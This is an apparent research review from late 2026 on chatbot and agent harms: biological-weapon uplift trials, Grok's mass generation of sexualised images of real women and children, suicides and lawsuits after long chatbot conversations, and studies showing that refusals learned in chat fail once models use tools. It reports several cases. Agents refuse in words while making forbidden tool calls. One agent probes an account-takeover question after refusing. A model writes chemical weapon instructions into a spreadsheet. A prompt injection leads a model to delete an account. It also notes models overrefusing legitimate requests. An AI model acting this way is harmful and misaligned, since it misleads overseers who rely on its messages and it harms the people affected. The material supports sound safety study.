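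By June the results were more worrying. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, five teams of three, each including a biologist with a doctorate and a skilled user of language models, again wrote plans for causing a catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. The most striking result came from a defensive exercise, in which pairs used the model to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist instead. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all of the specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the work, which the pairs did in 16 hours, would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. No pair worked without the model to test that estimate, but the ranking suggests that the model could make up for missing expertise.

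Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a similar exercise with slightly different results. Of the five pairs, the two with specialists scored marginally higher, but graders still could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists'. The specialists' remaining advantage was that they spotted small technical problems the model had missed. In separate tests of the model's help with weapons, biology experts gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. None of those who had tested both models rated it above Mythos 5.

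None of these tests of Mythos 5.1 compares randomly assigned people with and without the model. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the trials take a lot of effort and would be unlikely to change its assessment. As a precaution, it treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, though it acknowledges that it is hard to be sure. MCNAIR criticized the company's assessment in a review and asked it to run larger tests with human participants and bring in independent assessors. The request is reasonable, since the public evidence on the newest models consists mostly of expert opinion and exercises with a handful of people, run or commissioned by the companies that sell the models.

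### When the user is the bottleneck

In several of these studies, the person using the model made the outcome worse. The models in Zhang's study often did better alone than with a novice. Mythos Preview, working as an agent, wrote protocols about as good as those of biologists who had 16 hours and access to the same model. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks that require both biology and software skills, and every agent beat the median human expert on all three.

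A chat model's user has to know what to ask, supply the relevant details and notice when an answer is wrong. Active Site's participants often didn't do this well. Forty percent of those with models never uploaded a photograph, although many things in the work were easier to show than to describe. An agent can look things up, test its own calculations and try again without the user having to think of the right question. If the user limits the result, an agent could raise the risk even with the same underlying model.

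This supports the view that autonomy makes models more dangerous, but only to a point. Each agent run of Mythos Preview still contained three to five critical failures, so removing the human did not produce a working protocol. Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. An agent might therefore remove a useful check for a specialist, while for a novice it would mainly remove an obstacle. In either case, people still have to do the physical work, at least until laboratories automate much more of it. That may change, since one of the tasks in ABC-Bench was writing code for laboratory robots.

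The evidence also doesn't show that chat models can do without harm prevention. The knowledge that makes an agent dangerous is in the same weights, and developers can't rely on users being too unskilled to get at it. Active Site's participants had four hours of training in using language models. People now have far more practice, and the reanalysis suggests that newer models take less skill to use. Someone with partial training in the dangerous work is even better placed, and can get past a particular obstacle through conversation alone.

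Refusing a complete novice's laboratory questions probably prevented only a little harm with a mid-2025 model, because the answers helped only a little. The same refusal may prevent more harm today, but trials are too slow to show developers when that changes. Companies released four new frontier models while Active Site's trial was running, according to a METR article by one of the trial's researchers. The trial cost $1.9 million, and its results appeared about six months after the last session. Filters also take months to build, so METR advises developers to have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

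## Illegal content and harm to the user

The uplift trials measured how much an answer helps with a later step, but some harms happen in the chat itself. A sexual image of a real child is illegal as soon as a model produces it, and a conversation can directly harm the person having it. Neither harm requires tools or a long task, so these are the clearest counterexamples to the view that only agents are dangerous. They also allow a more direct test of whether safeguards work, because one company made its product less restrictive and then tightened it again within weeks.

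### Who is harmed by a synthetic image

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed, explains in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that most generated images have victims, even though no camera recorded the abuse they show. Offenders often train image models on pictures of real abuse, then use the models to make new pictures of known victims. Some subscription sites sell access to models based on those victims' likenesses. "Nudifying" tools can also victimize a child whom nobody has ever abused, by turning an ordinary photograph into a compromising one. The IWF fears that extortion gangs will use these tools.

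The hardest case is a sexual image of a child who doesn't exist. The Internet Watch Foundation says such images can make viewers more likely to abuse children in person, but this is much harder to establish than harm to an identifiable child. American courts also give the person who made the image the most protection in these cases.

Fake explicit images harm adults through humiliation and loss of control, even when nobody believes the images are genuine. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which showed isolation and a breakdown of social life as well as immediate distress. The commentator Ashley St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that users had turned pictures from her X profile into explicit images, some showing her as a minor.

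### The law in late 2026

American law on sexual images of children depends largely on whether a real child is identifiable. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appear to show children, reasoning that no child was abused to make them. The ruling left in place a separate ban on altering pictures of real children, and several appeals courts have since upheld convictions under it. In 2003 Congress passed a narrower law against images of child abuse, including drawings and computer-generated pictures, that requires prosecutors to prove the images are obscene.

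*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) gives some protection to obscene images kept at home. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that case in *United States v. Anderegg* to dismiss a charge that a man had possessed obscene AI-generated images of children. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing them stand, and the government appealed the dismissal. An American may therefore have a constitutional defence for keeping a wholly invented image but not for sending it.

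For adults, the main federal law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people online without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images when a victim reports them. Only the Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal duty. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) points out that the law covers people who share images and platforms that host them, but not those who request them or teach others how to make them. Users of the forums it studied knew this.

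Under British law, a user can commit an offence just by asking a chat model for certain intimate images. Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, explains that possessing an intimate image of anyone under 18 is illegal, even if the image is artificial. Sharing or threatening to share an intimate image of a person of any age without their consent is also illegal. Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime to create such an image or ask for one.

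However, the Online Safety Act does not regulate a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't generate pornography. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the standalone version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, for creating illegal images. For services that the Act does cover, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) set out tougher rules in November.

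The European Union, by contrast, has regulated the product before making criminal law uniform. In July 2026 it amended its AI Act, and the new provisions have applied since 2 December. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not sell AI systems that are intended for making child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, or that lack reasonable safety measures to prevent users from making them. A general chat product that can edit photographs therefore needs safeguards to be legal, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the rule on child abuse material leaves room for defences under national law.

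The IWF complains that AI-generated child abuse images are still not illegal in every EU member state. According to EUbusiness, EU negotiators agreed in June on rules that would close this gap by criminalising both the use of technology to generate such images and AI systems for producing them. For images of adults, an EU directive on violence against women requires states to punish people who make sexual deepfakes and then share them widely. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group, argues that making the image should be enough for punishment.

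### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the IWF found 8,029 realistic AI-generated pictures and films of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. IWF analysts include an item only if they cannot tell it from a real photograph or film, which is also when British law treats it as one. They recorded another 81 AI images, such as cartoons, in a separate category of prohibited material.

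Although the total rose only 14%, far more of it was video. It consists of 4,586 images and 3,443 videos, whereas The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports that analysts found only 13 such videos in 2024. The 14% rise implies a 2024 total of about 7,000, nearly all of it images, so the number of images must have fallen by about a third. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, reports that 65% of the AI-generated videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

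Headlines about a 154% increase use a different unit, the report, which can contain many images. The IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) records a rise from 193 to 491 in reports that contained realistic AI material.

None of these figures measures how much material people make. Analysts count only what the public reports and what they find online, so they miss images that stay on somebody's computer or in a private chat. AI images were only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, but that share might reflect where analysts can look as much as what offenders do. The figures also don't separate material by the tool that made it, so they can't show how much comes from mainstream chat products. Some offenders use open-weight models, whose output chat products' filters can't block.

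In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The figures include images altered without AI.

### What Grok allowed

The clearest evidence on safeguards in a mainstream product comes from Grok. Grok has its own app and website, as well as an account on the social network X, which xAI owns. Anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. One request on X replaced the four separate steps that Fontana and colleagues say making such an image used to take: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the picture in private, and distributing it somewhere else.

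On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. Two days later Musk posted a generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. AI Forensics found that simple requests worked and users did not have to trick the system.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Several groups then estimated how many of the images were sexual.

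| Who measured | Period | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million over 11 days |
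| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Not stated | Under 10% showed people in minimal attire |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | About 3% produced a sexual image that the user had explicitly asked for |

The percentages don't form a single trend, because each group counted something different. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, included images of anybody in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or establish consent. Some of the three million pictures may therefore show willing adults or people already wearing bikinis. Fontana and colleagues used a much stricter test, in which a person confirmed that the user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and that Grok had supplied it.

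The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. Even the low end is several times the number of AI-generated abuse images that the IWF confirmed in all of 2025, though the comparison is loose because a generated picture of a child in a bikini may not meet the legal definition that the IWF applies.

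### What the company and regulators did

On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. St. Clair told Fortune that this left victims with the burden of going to the police. The following week X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website.

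X was slower to remove what Grok had already posted. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on 15 January, and some images remained available at their direct URLs after X had removed the posts.

Regulators opened cases quickly but have closed few of them. French authorities began an investigation on 2 January. Ofcom opened one on 12 January, the day Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and California's attorney general did so on 14 January. The European Commission announced an investigation on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and Britain's data protection regulator began one in February.

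Eleven months after opening its case, Ofcom has not said whether it thinks X broke the law. It spent part of February and March testing X and Grok from its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom narrowed the investigation in October to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that had exposed unverified users to pornography. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

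### Did the safeguards reduce the harm?

AI Forensics found that the share of images on X showing minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% over two weeks in January, and the total number of images fell too. Paying users had made 22% of images before the change. If they continued at the same rate and everyone else stopped, the number of images showing minimal attire fell by about 96% (0.22 × 10/53 is about 0.04). This estimate is rough, because some people may have subscribed to continue and others may have lost interest.

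Fading interest can't explain everything, because the new limits also blocked people who still wanted the images. Conger and colleagues report that Grok began to ignore requests it had previously fulfilled. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, June 2026) cites researchers who said filters appeared to have reduced "undress" content, although explicit deepfakes remained.

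The surge is at least as informative as the fall. Grok produced at least 1.8 million images in nine days, while Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, hosted only 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Part of the gap arises because pictures take less work than videos and because Musk's posts gave the feature more publicity than any forum could get. But most of these users had presumably not been making such images elsewhere the week before, although tools for undressing people in photographs existed long before December 2025. The usual argument that Grok added little because other tools were available overlooks these new users, as do models of marginal risk that hold the number of attempts fixed. The added attempts may have accounted for most of the harm in this case.

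The cases that remained after January show the limits of filtering. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 conversations in which Grok made a sexualised image of a real person on request. In 57 of them, the user claimed to be the person depicted. Users often asked for small edits, such as opening a shirt, changing a pose or making fabric transparent. A filter that checks only for nudity or explicit words would miss many of these requests. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the photograph, the request and the result together before anything is posted.

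Monitoring accounts might have helped as much. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine of those users made a fifth of the images, so X could have removed about 310 cases by suspending them. But about 670 users appear only once in the sample. A refusal is most likely to stop people like these, who may never have looked for a specialised tool.

More determined users can go elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three other sites after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Mr. Deepfakes closed, both within about a week in spring 2025. It used trends in other kinds of pornography on each site to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without these events. Actual activity exceeded the estimate on all three sites. On one site the rise began before either event, so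 the closure can't have caused all of it, and platforms had no duty to remove images until a year later. Still, the study gives no sign that the most committed users stopped.

Some of Grok's users had an even easier alternative in the Grok chatbot itself. Reuters reporters found that it kept making sexualised images after X restricted the public account, even when they warned it that the subjects were vulnerable or would be humiliated. AI Forensics had found that material on Grok's own site was far more explicit than anything on X. Moving people from X to the app probably reduced the harm, because private images spread less than public ones. But a company loses much of the benefit if it filters one of its products and leaves the other open.

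Grok on X published its images without a person checking them first, so a sceptic could object that it was not purely a chat model. The objection is fair when it comes to how the images spread. But Grok only replied where it was asked, without planning or taking a series of steps, and all the intent came from the people making the requests. The private app had no publishing step at all.

### Deaths that followed long conversations

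The second kind of harm falls on the user. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI, a role-playing chatbot service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech and let most of the claims proceed, including one that treated the app as a defective product. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. Later plaintiffs can cite the ruling, but because the case settled, no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

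*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a general assistant rather than a companion chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued in a California state court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him dangerous information, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. In November 2025 OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said he had thought about suicide for years beforehand, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

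Both sides could be right about the transcript, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still undermine that advice in its other replies. On the day the suit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows longer.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three from people who said ChatGPT had contributed to delusions or other psychological crises. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's paranoid beliefs about her. If that is correct, a conversation can harm someone who never took part in it. These complaints are allegations, and plaintiffs' lawyers choose the most damaging passages from very long transcripts.

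### What is known about causation

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis in a given week. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. About 0.07% (560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% (1.2 million) appeared unusually attached to the chatbot. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that the estimates could change as its methods improved.

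The figures show how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, whether or not it caused their distress. In a US government survey for 2023, about 5% of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. A product with hundreds of millions of users will have many such users even if it has no effect on them.

The same problem makes it hard to draw conclusions from individual deaths. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users were typical, some 72,000 of them would die that way in a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and a fair number would have used it shortly beforehand. But if it raised or lowered the risk by just 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year. Neither effect would be visible in national statistics, and prevented deaths would not lead to lawsuits.

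Experiments have not settled whether chatbots harm their users. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not how long people talked, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. In a trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025) at Dartmouth, people with a purpose-built therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list, but that chatbot had clinical supervision, which ordinary products lack. No trial could ethically test whether a chatbot with poor safeguards drives vulnerable people to suicide.

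It seems very likely that a chatbot's replies sometimes matter to a person in crisis, because other people's words do. The net effect across all users is unknown, but that doesn't excuse a plainly dangerous reply, which a developer can identify and correct without knowing how many deaths it causes.

On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI judged 91% of an updated GPT-5's responses satisfactory, compared with 77% for the previous version. However, clinicians who graded answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and the test did not measure effects on users.

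Refusal is also a poor way to protect users in crisis. A model that ends the conversation whenever somebody mentions suicide may leave a frightened person alone, and perhaps less willing to seek help from a human. Better options include responding with care, noticing when someone gets worse over weeks, and involving another person, all of which require the developer to look at more than one message. This makes safeguards for users in crisis harder to design than a ban on digitally undressing strangers, which barely affects legitimate users.

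### Whether it matters that these harms are not catastrophic

Someone who worries mainly about agents can accept all this and reply that none of it is catastrophic. Losing control of AI might kill everyone, while society could still respond to the harms from Grok and from long conversations, however grave. Those harms also fall outside California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident.

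The reply is right about the difference in scale, and it supports the claim that the very worst outcomes depend on autonomy. It gives less support to the claim that refusals and filters in chat do little for safety. That would follow only if "safety" meant only preventing catastrophe, and few people would deny that the complaints of Garcia, or of a woman digitally undressed on X, are about safety. Even under the narrow definition, the sceptic would have to account for chat models that help people build weapons.

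The single-incident requirement is also poorly suited to the way chat products cause harm. One decision by a developer can affect millions of separate conversations, as X's choice about photo editing took effect for everyone at once. If a change to ChatGPT raised suicide risk by 1%, the extra deaths in a year would be more than 14 times California's threshold of 50. But they would happen one at a time in different places, and perhaps nobody would connect them.

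The argument that effort is better spent on agents is weak where a safeguard takes little effort. X achieved a large reduction within about two weeks of the surge, which suggests that the basic safeguard was not slow or difficult to add. In the European Union, a company that left out that safeguard to concentrate on agents could no longer legally sell the product.

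## Why refusals learned in chat can fail once a model has tools

Developers teach refusal mostly in conversation, so the training may not carry over when the same model has access to a browser or a company database. Since 2024, researchers comparing the two settings have repeatedly found that models with tools comply with some requests they refuse in chat. The number of such requests varies widely between models.

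### The first comparisons

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, wrote two versions of 100 harmful tasks, one for a chat model and one for an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, the user asks the chat model for an email that would persuade somebody to reveal a social security number, and tells the browser agent to write that email to a particular address. The browser versions kept the same meaning and added only the details an agent would need. In this part of the study, the researchers made the requests plainly, without trying to get past the model's refusals. Most of the tasks ran on imitation websites, where the agents' actions did not reach the public.

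GPT-4o attempted 12 of the 100 tasks as a chat model and 74 as a browser agent. The agent built on GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67. But the other six agents attempted between 10 and 25. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 lost the fewest refusals, and their agents attempted 11 and 10. So even in 2024, some models kept most of their refusals in a browser. The figures count attempts, whether or not the agent would have succeeded, and the model that graded them mistook some refusals for attempts and some attempts for refusals.

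Two further tests by Kumar and colleagues narrowed down the cause. They gave the chat models simple tools, such as one for sending email, and the models refused about as reliably as before. They also put a very long web page in front of each chat request, and only Gemini 1.5 became noticeably more compliant. Neither tools nor length alone explained the drop in refusals, which appeared when the model worked inside a full agent, with web pages to read, a history of its own actions, and software that repeatedly prompted it for its next action.

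In chat, a refusal usually ends the matter because the user gets nothing else. But an agent's software may respond to a refusal by prompting the model for its next action, which may help explain why some agents in the logs refused and then acted anyway. One agent, told to get into another person's account by answering a security question, refused five times in a row and then clicked on the question to see whether it could choose an easier one.

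Suppose software prompts a model ten times during a task, and the model has a 90% chance of refusing each time. The chance that it refuses every time is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it acts at least once in about 65% of tasks. In a chat where it is prompted only once, it would comply 10% of the time. Real refusals are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. Software that ended the task at the first refusal would remove this weakness without new training.

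Other early work found losses of a similar size. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the same model refused all of them on its own. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?* (2025), Chiang and colleagues also warn that many tests use mock-up websites, which could give misleading results.

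### Refusing in words while acting

An agent produces both messages and tool calls, which can contradict each other. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, access to imitation databases in fields such as medicine, finance and law. They then asked for things the models should not do, mostly in wording designed to get past refusals. For each run, they checked whether the final message refused and whether any tool call broke a rule.

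In one run, a model queried clinical data and exported a document while writing that it had to follow data protection protocols. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message but put the real personal details in the tool call.

How often these contradictions occurred depended on the model and on the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's refusals (211 of 266) came with a forbidden call. The figure was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the prompt required the model to check that each action was authorised. Under that second prompt, the six models together refused in words but still broke a rule in 219 runs, about 5% of the total.

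The cautious prompt also made forbidden calls much less common overall. GPT-5.2 avoided them in 73% of runs, up from 31% with a neutral prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided them in 95%, up from 80%.

Some of the contradictions may be less alarming than they sound. If a model opened a record, found that it was private and declined to reveal it, Cartagena and Teixeira would count that as a refusal with a forbidden call. It is still a breach, but the person asking gets nothing. Claude also did well in large part because it used no tools in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. When the models did use tools, each of the six broke a rule in more than three-quarters of those runs. But in four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data broke a rule, so this figure is a poor measure of how well a model would choose between permitted and forbidden calls.

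A larger limitation is that the models had tools in every run, so Cartagena and Teixeira did not measure which of these requests the same models would have refused in ordinary chat. Their study therefore can't show how much chat training carries over, although they write in the subtitle that text safety "does not transfer". It does show that a refusal message is not reliable evidence of what an agent has done, so a company that monitors only its agents' messages will miss some forbidden actions.

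### The same requests with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) compared how five open-weight models handled harmful requests in chat and with tools. The study used 384 matched sets of requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set contained a chat request, a similar request to a model with tools, and a third that added pressure to comply. Claude Opus 5 judged whether each chat answer was a refusal. Fixed rules classified tool calls as unsafe if, for example, they asked for protected data or lacked a required approval.

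The main measure, conditioned divergence, is the share of requests refused in chat that still led to an unsafe tool call:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call) / (all requests refused in chat)

The formula leaves out requests that the model answered in chat, so a model doesn't score badly just because it seldom refuses.

Llama 3.1 refused about 292 of the 384 chat requests (76%). When it had tools, about 67 of those 292 requests (22.9%) led to an unsafe call. For the rest, the model either called no tool or made only calls that broke no rule.

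Llama made unsafe calls in about 111 of the 384 sets (28.9%). Of these, 67 involved requests it had refused in chat. The other 44 were among the 92 requests it had not refused, a rate of 48%. The last column of the table gives this rate for each model.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Unsafe call after not refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
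| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Conditioned divergence, the share of chat refusals that failed once the model had tools, ranged from 10% to 52%. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely to fail with tools. A developer therefore can't estimate an agent's safety from the underlying model's chat refusal rate.

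However, all five models were less likely to make an unsafe call on requests they had refused in chat than on requests they had not. For Llama and Gemma, the risk was about half as high. This doesn't prove that chat training caused the difference, because the refused requests may have been more obviously harmful, but it is what one would expect if refusals partly carried over to tool use.

Command R's figure is low mainly because the model often didn't use tools, even for harmless requests. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It used tools on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, which would make it a less useful agent.

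Compared with a neutral system prompt, one with safety reminders reduced conditioned divergence for every model. It fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama, from 63% to 39% for Qwen, and from 8% to 4% for Command R, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. A short instruction can't teach a model much about medical privacy or financial crime, so the large improvements in Gemma and Llama suggest that these models could already recognise many of the harmful requests, but that the ordinary tool setting didn't trigger the caution they showed in chat.

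Added pressure had less effect than the tools and the wording that came with them. The pressure raised conditioned divergence from 52% to 66% for Qwen and from 29% to 35% for Mistral, but not for the other three models.

Three limits affect how far the study's figures apply. The chat requests never mentioned tools, while the others asked for particular tools by name, so some of the gap may come from this more directive wording and not from the tools themselves. The models are also small or old by late-2026 standards, and the largest, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024. Finally, the researchers recorded the models' tool calls without carrying them out, so the models had no chance to see a result and then stop or do something worse.

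### Stronger models at a computer

Anthropic found a similar weakness in much stronger models in February 2026. In a small pilot for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, an AI auditor tested the model on a simulated computer, where the model operated ordinary office software through the screen. The model helped with kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only tests. In one case it filled a spreadsheet with instructions for making a chemical weapon, and in another it worked on the accounts of what appeared to be a violent criminal gang. Anthropic concluded that its standard training was probably less effective in this setting. The older Opus 4.5 gave similar results.

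Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* quotes a risk report from the same week, in which the company said both models knowingly supported such efforts "in small ways".

The system card gives examples from the pilot but no rates. It does give refusal rates for a separate set of malicious computer tasks, and CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* reproduces them. Without additional safeguards, Opus 4.6 refused 88.3% of the tasks and Opus 4.5 refused 88.4%, so each failed to refuse about one in nine.

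In the chemical weapon case, a person would still have had to read the spreadsheet and act on it to cause harm. The model produced the same kind of dangerous text that it would normally refuse to write in chat, but in a spreadsheet cell. A filter that checks only chat messages would miss this text, but might catch it if extended to what the model types into other programs.

Later results from Anthropic are mixed. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. On tests of computer-use safety, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer tasks about as often as other recent Claude models, even though it gave undesirable answers to single harmful chat requests somewhat more often than they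 did.

These results compare one model with another, not chat with computer use, so they don't show whether the gap from February has closed. They do suggest that developers need to test the two settings separately, because a model that scores well in chat can still have a weakness as an agent, and one that scores slightly worse isn't necessarily a more dangerous agent.

### Proposed causes

The simplest explanation is that refusal training contains too few examples of agents at work. Kumar and colleagues point out that this training often uses fairly short exchanges, whereas an agent reads whole web pages and a record of its own past actions. Developers also can't foresee every use of an agent. This explanation fits the finding that simple tools made little difference, since Kumar and colleagues infer that developers had already trained their models to refuse harmful requests involving such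 tools.

Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that writing text and choosing a tool call are partly separate processes inside the model, and that safety training has mostly changed the first. Their experiments observed only the models' behaviour, not these internal processes. A few sentences of cautious prompting substantially improved the tool calls, which suggests that the separation isn't complete. Some training also carries over from conversation to tool use, which would be hard to explain if the two had nothing in common.

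A second cause is that the harm in a tool call often depends on facts outside the call. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, but the same command to open a patient's medical record is right when it comes from the patient's doctor and wrong when it comes from a jealous former partner. A model that learned to refuse by recognising dangerous-looking text may therefore miss the harmful request.

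A third cause is that harm can be spread over steps that each look acceptable. In 53 of the 100 tasks that Kumar and colleagues wrote, the harm came from what the agent did on a website. Clicking an advertisement once is normal, but clicking it repeatedly to run up the advertiser's bill is fraud. Chiang and colleagues list acting in steps and the growing record of past actions among the features that make web agents more vulnerable than the model alone.

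The spread of harm over steps can only partly explain the early results. In the click-fraud task, the user said at the start that the purpose was fraud, so the model didn't have to infer it from the clicks. The spread matters more when the user hides the purpose, a situation most of these tests did not try to reproduce.

### Permissions in place of refusals

If refusals are unreliable in agents, a developer could rely on limiting what an agent is able to do. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that this is the only approach that can work. Refusal suits harmful content, they say, because withholding the text prevents the harm. The harm in an action lies elsewhere, in the difference between the authority the agent uses and the authority the user gave it. They write the condition for a safe scope as:

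auth(a) ⊆ A

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder, and the agent uses a tool with access to the whole account. The agent may tidy the folder perfectly and still use more authority than the user granted. A test that only counts refusals can't detect this, because the request was harmless and the agent was right to accept it.

Li and Zhao recommend least privilege, an old principle in computer security that gives each program only the access its task needs. A separate program would check every tool call against A, then allow it, narrow it or ask a person. *Building Browser Agents* (2025), which draws on experience running one as a product, similarly concludes that safe browser agents need better architecture instead of better models.

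Li and Zhao also make the stronger claim that training cannot make an agent's actions safe, because the model never sees what the user has authorised. Some of their evidence concerns prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. Researchers gave a model trained to reject such instructions a hidden request to delete a user's account. Across attacks of this kind, the model carried out the deletion 78% of the time, while the original model, without the extra training, refused. Models with this training also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original.

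This is good evidence that a crude defence can make an agent less useful and less safe, but poor evidence that no training can help, because the original model's refusal to carry out the deletion also came from its weights. The evidence also concerns instructions from strangers, while refusal training in chat deals mainly with harmful requests from users. A model that is bad at spotting hidden instructions could still be good at refusing to help its user commit fraud.

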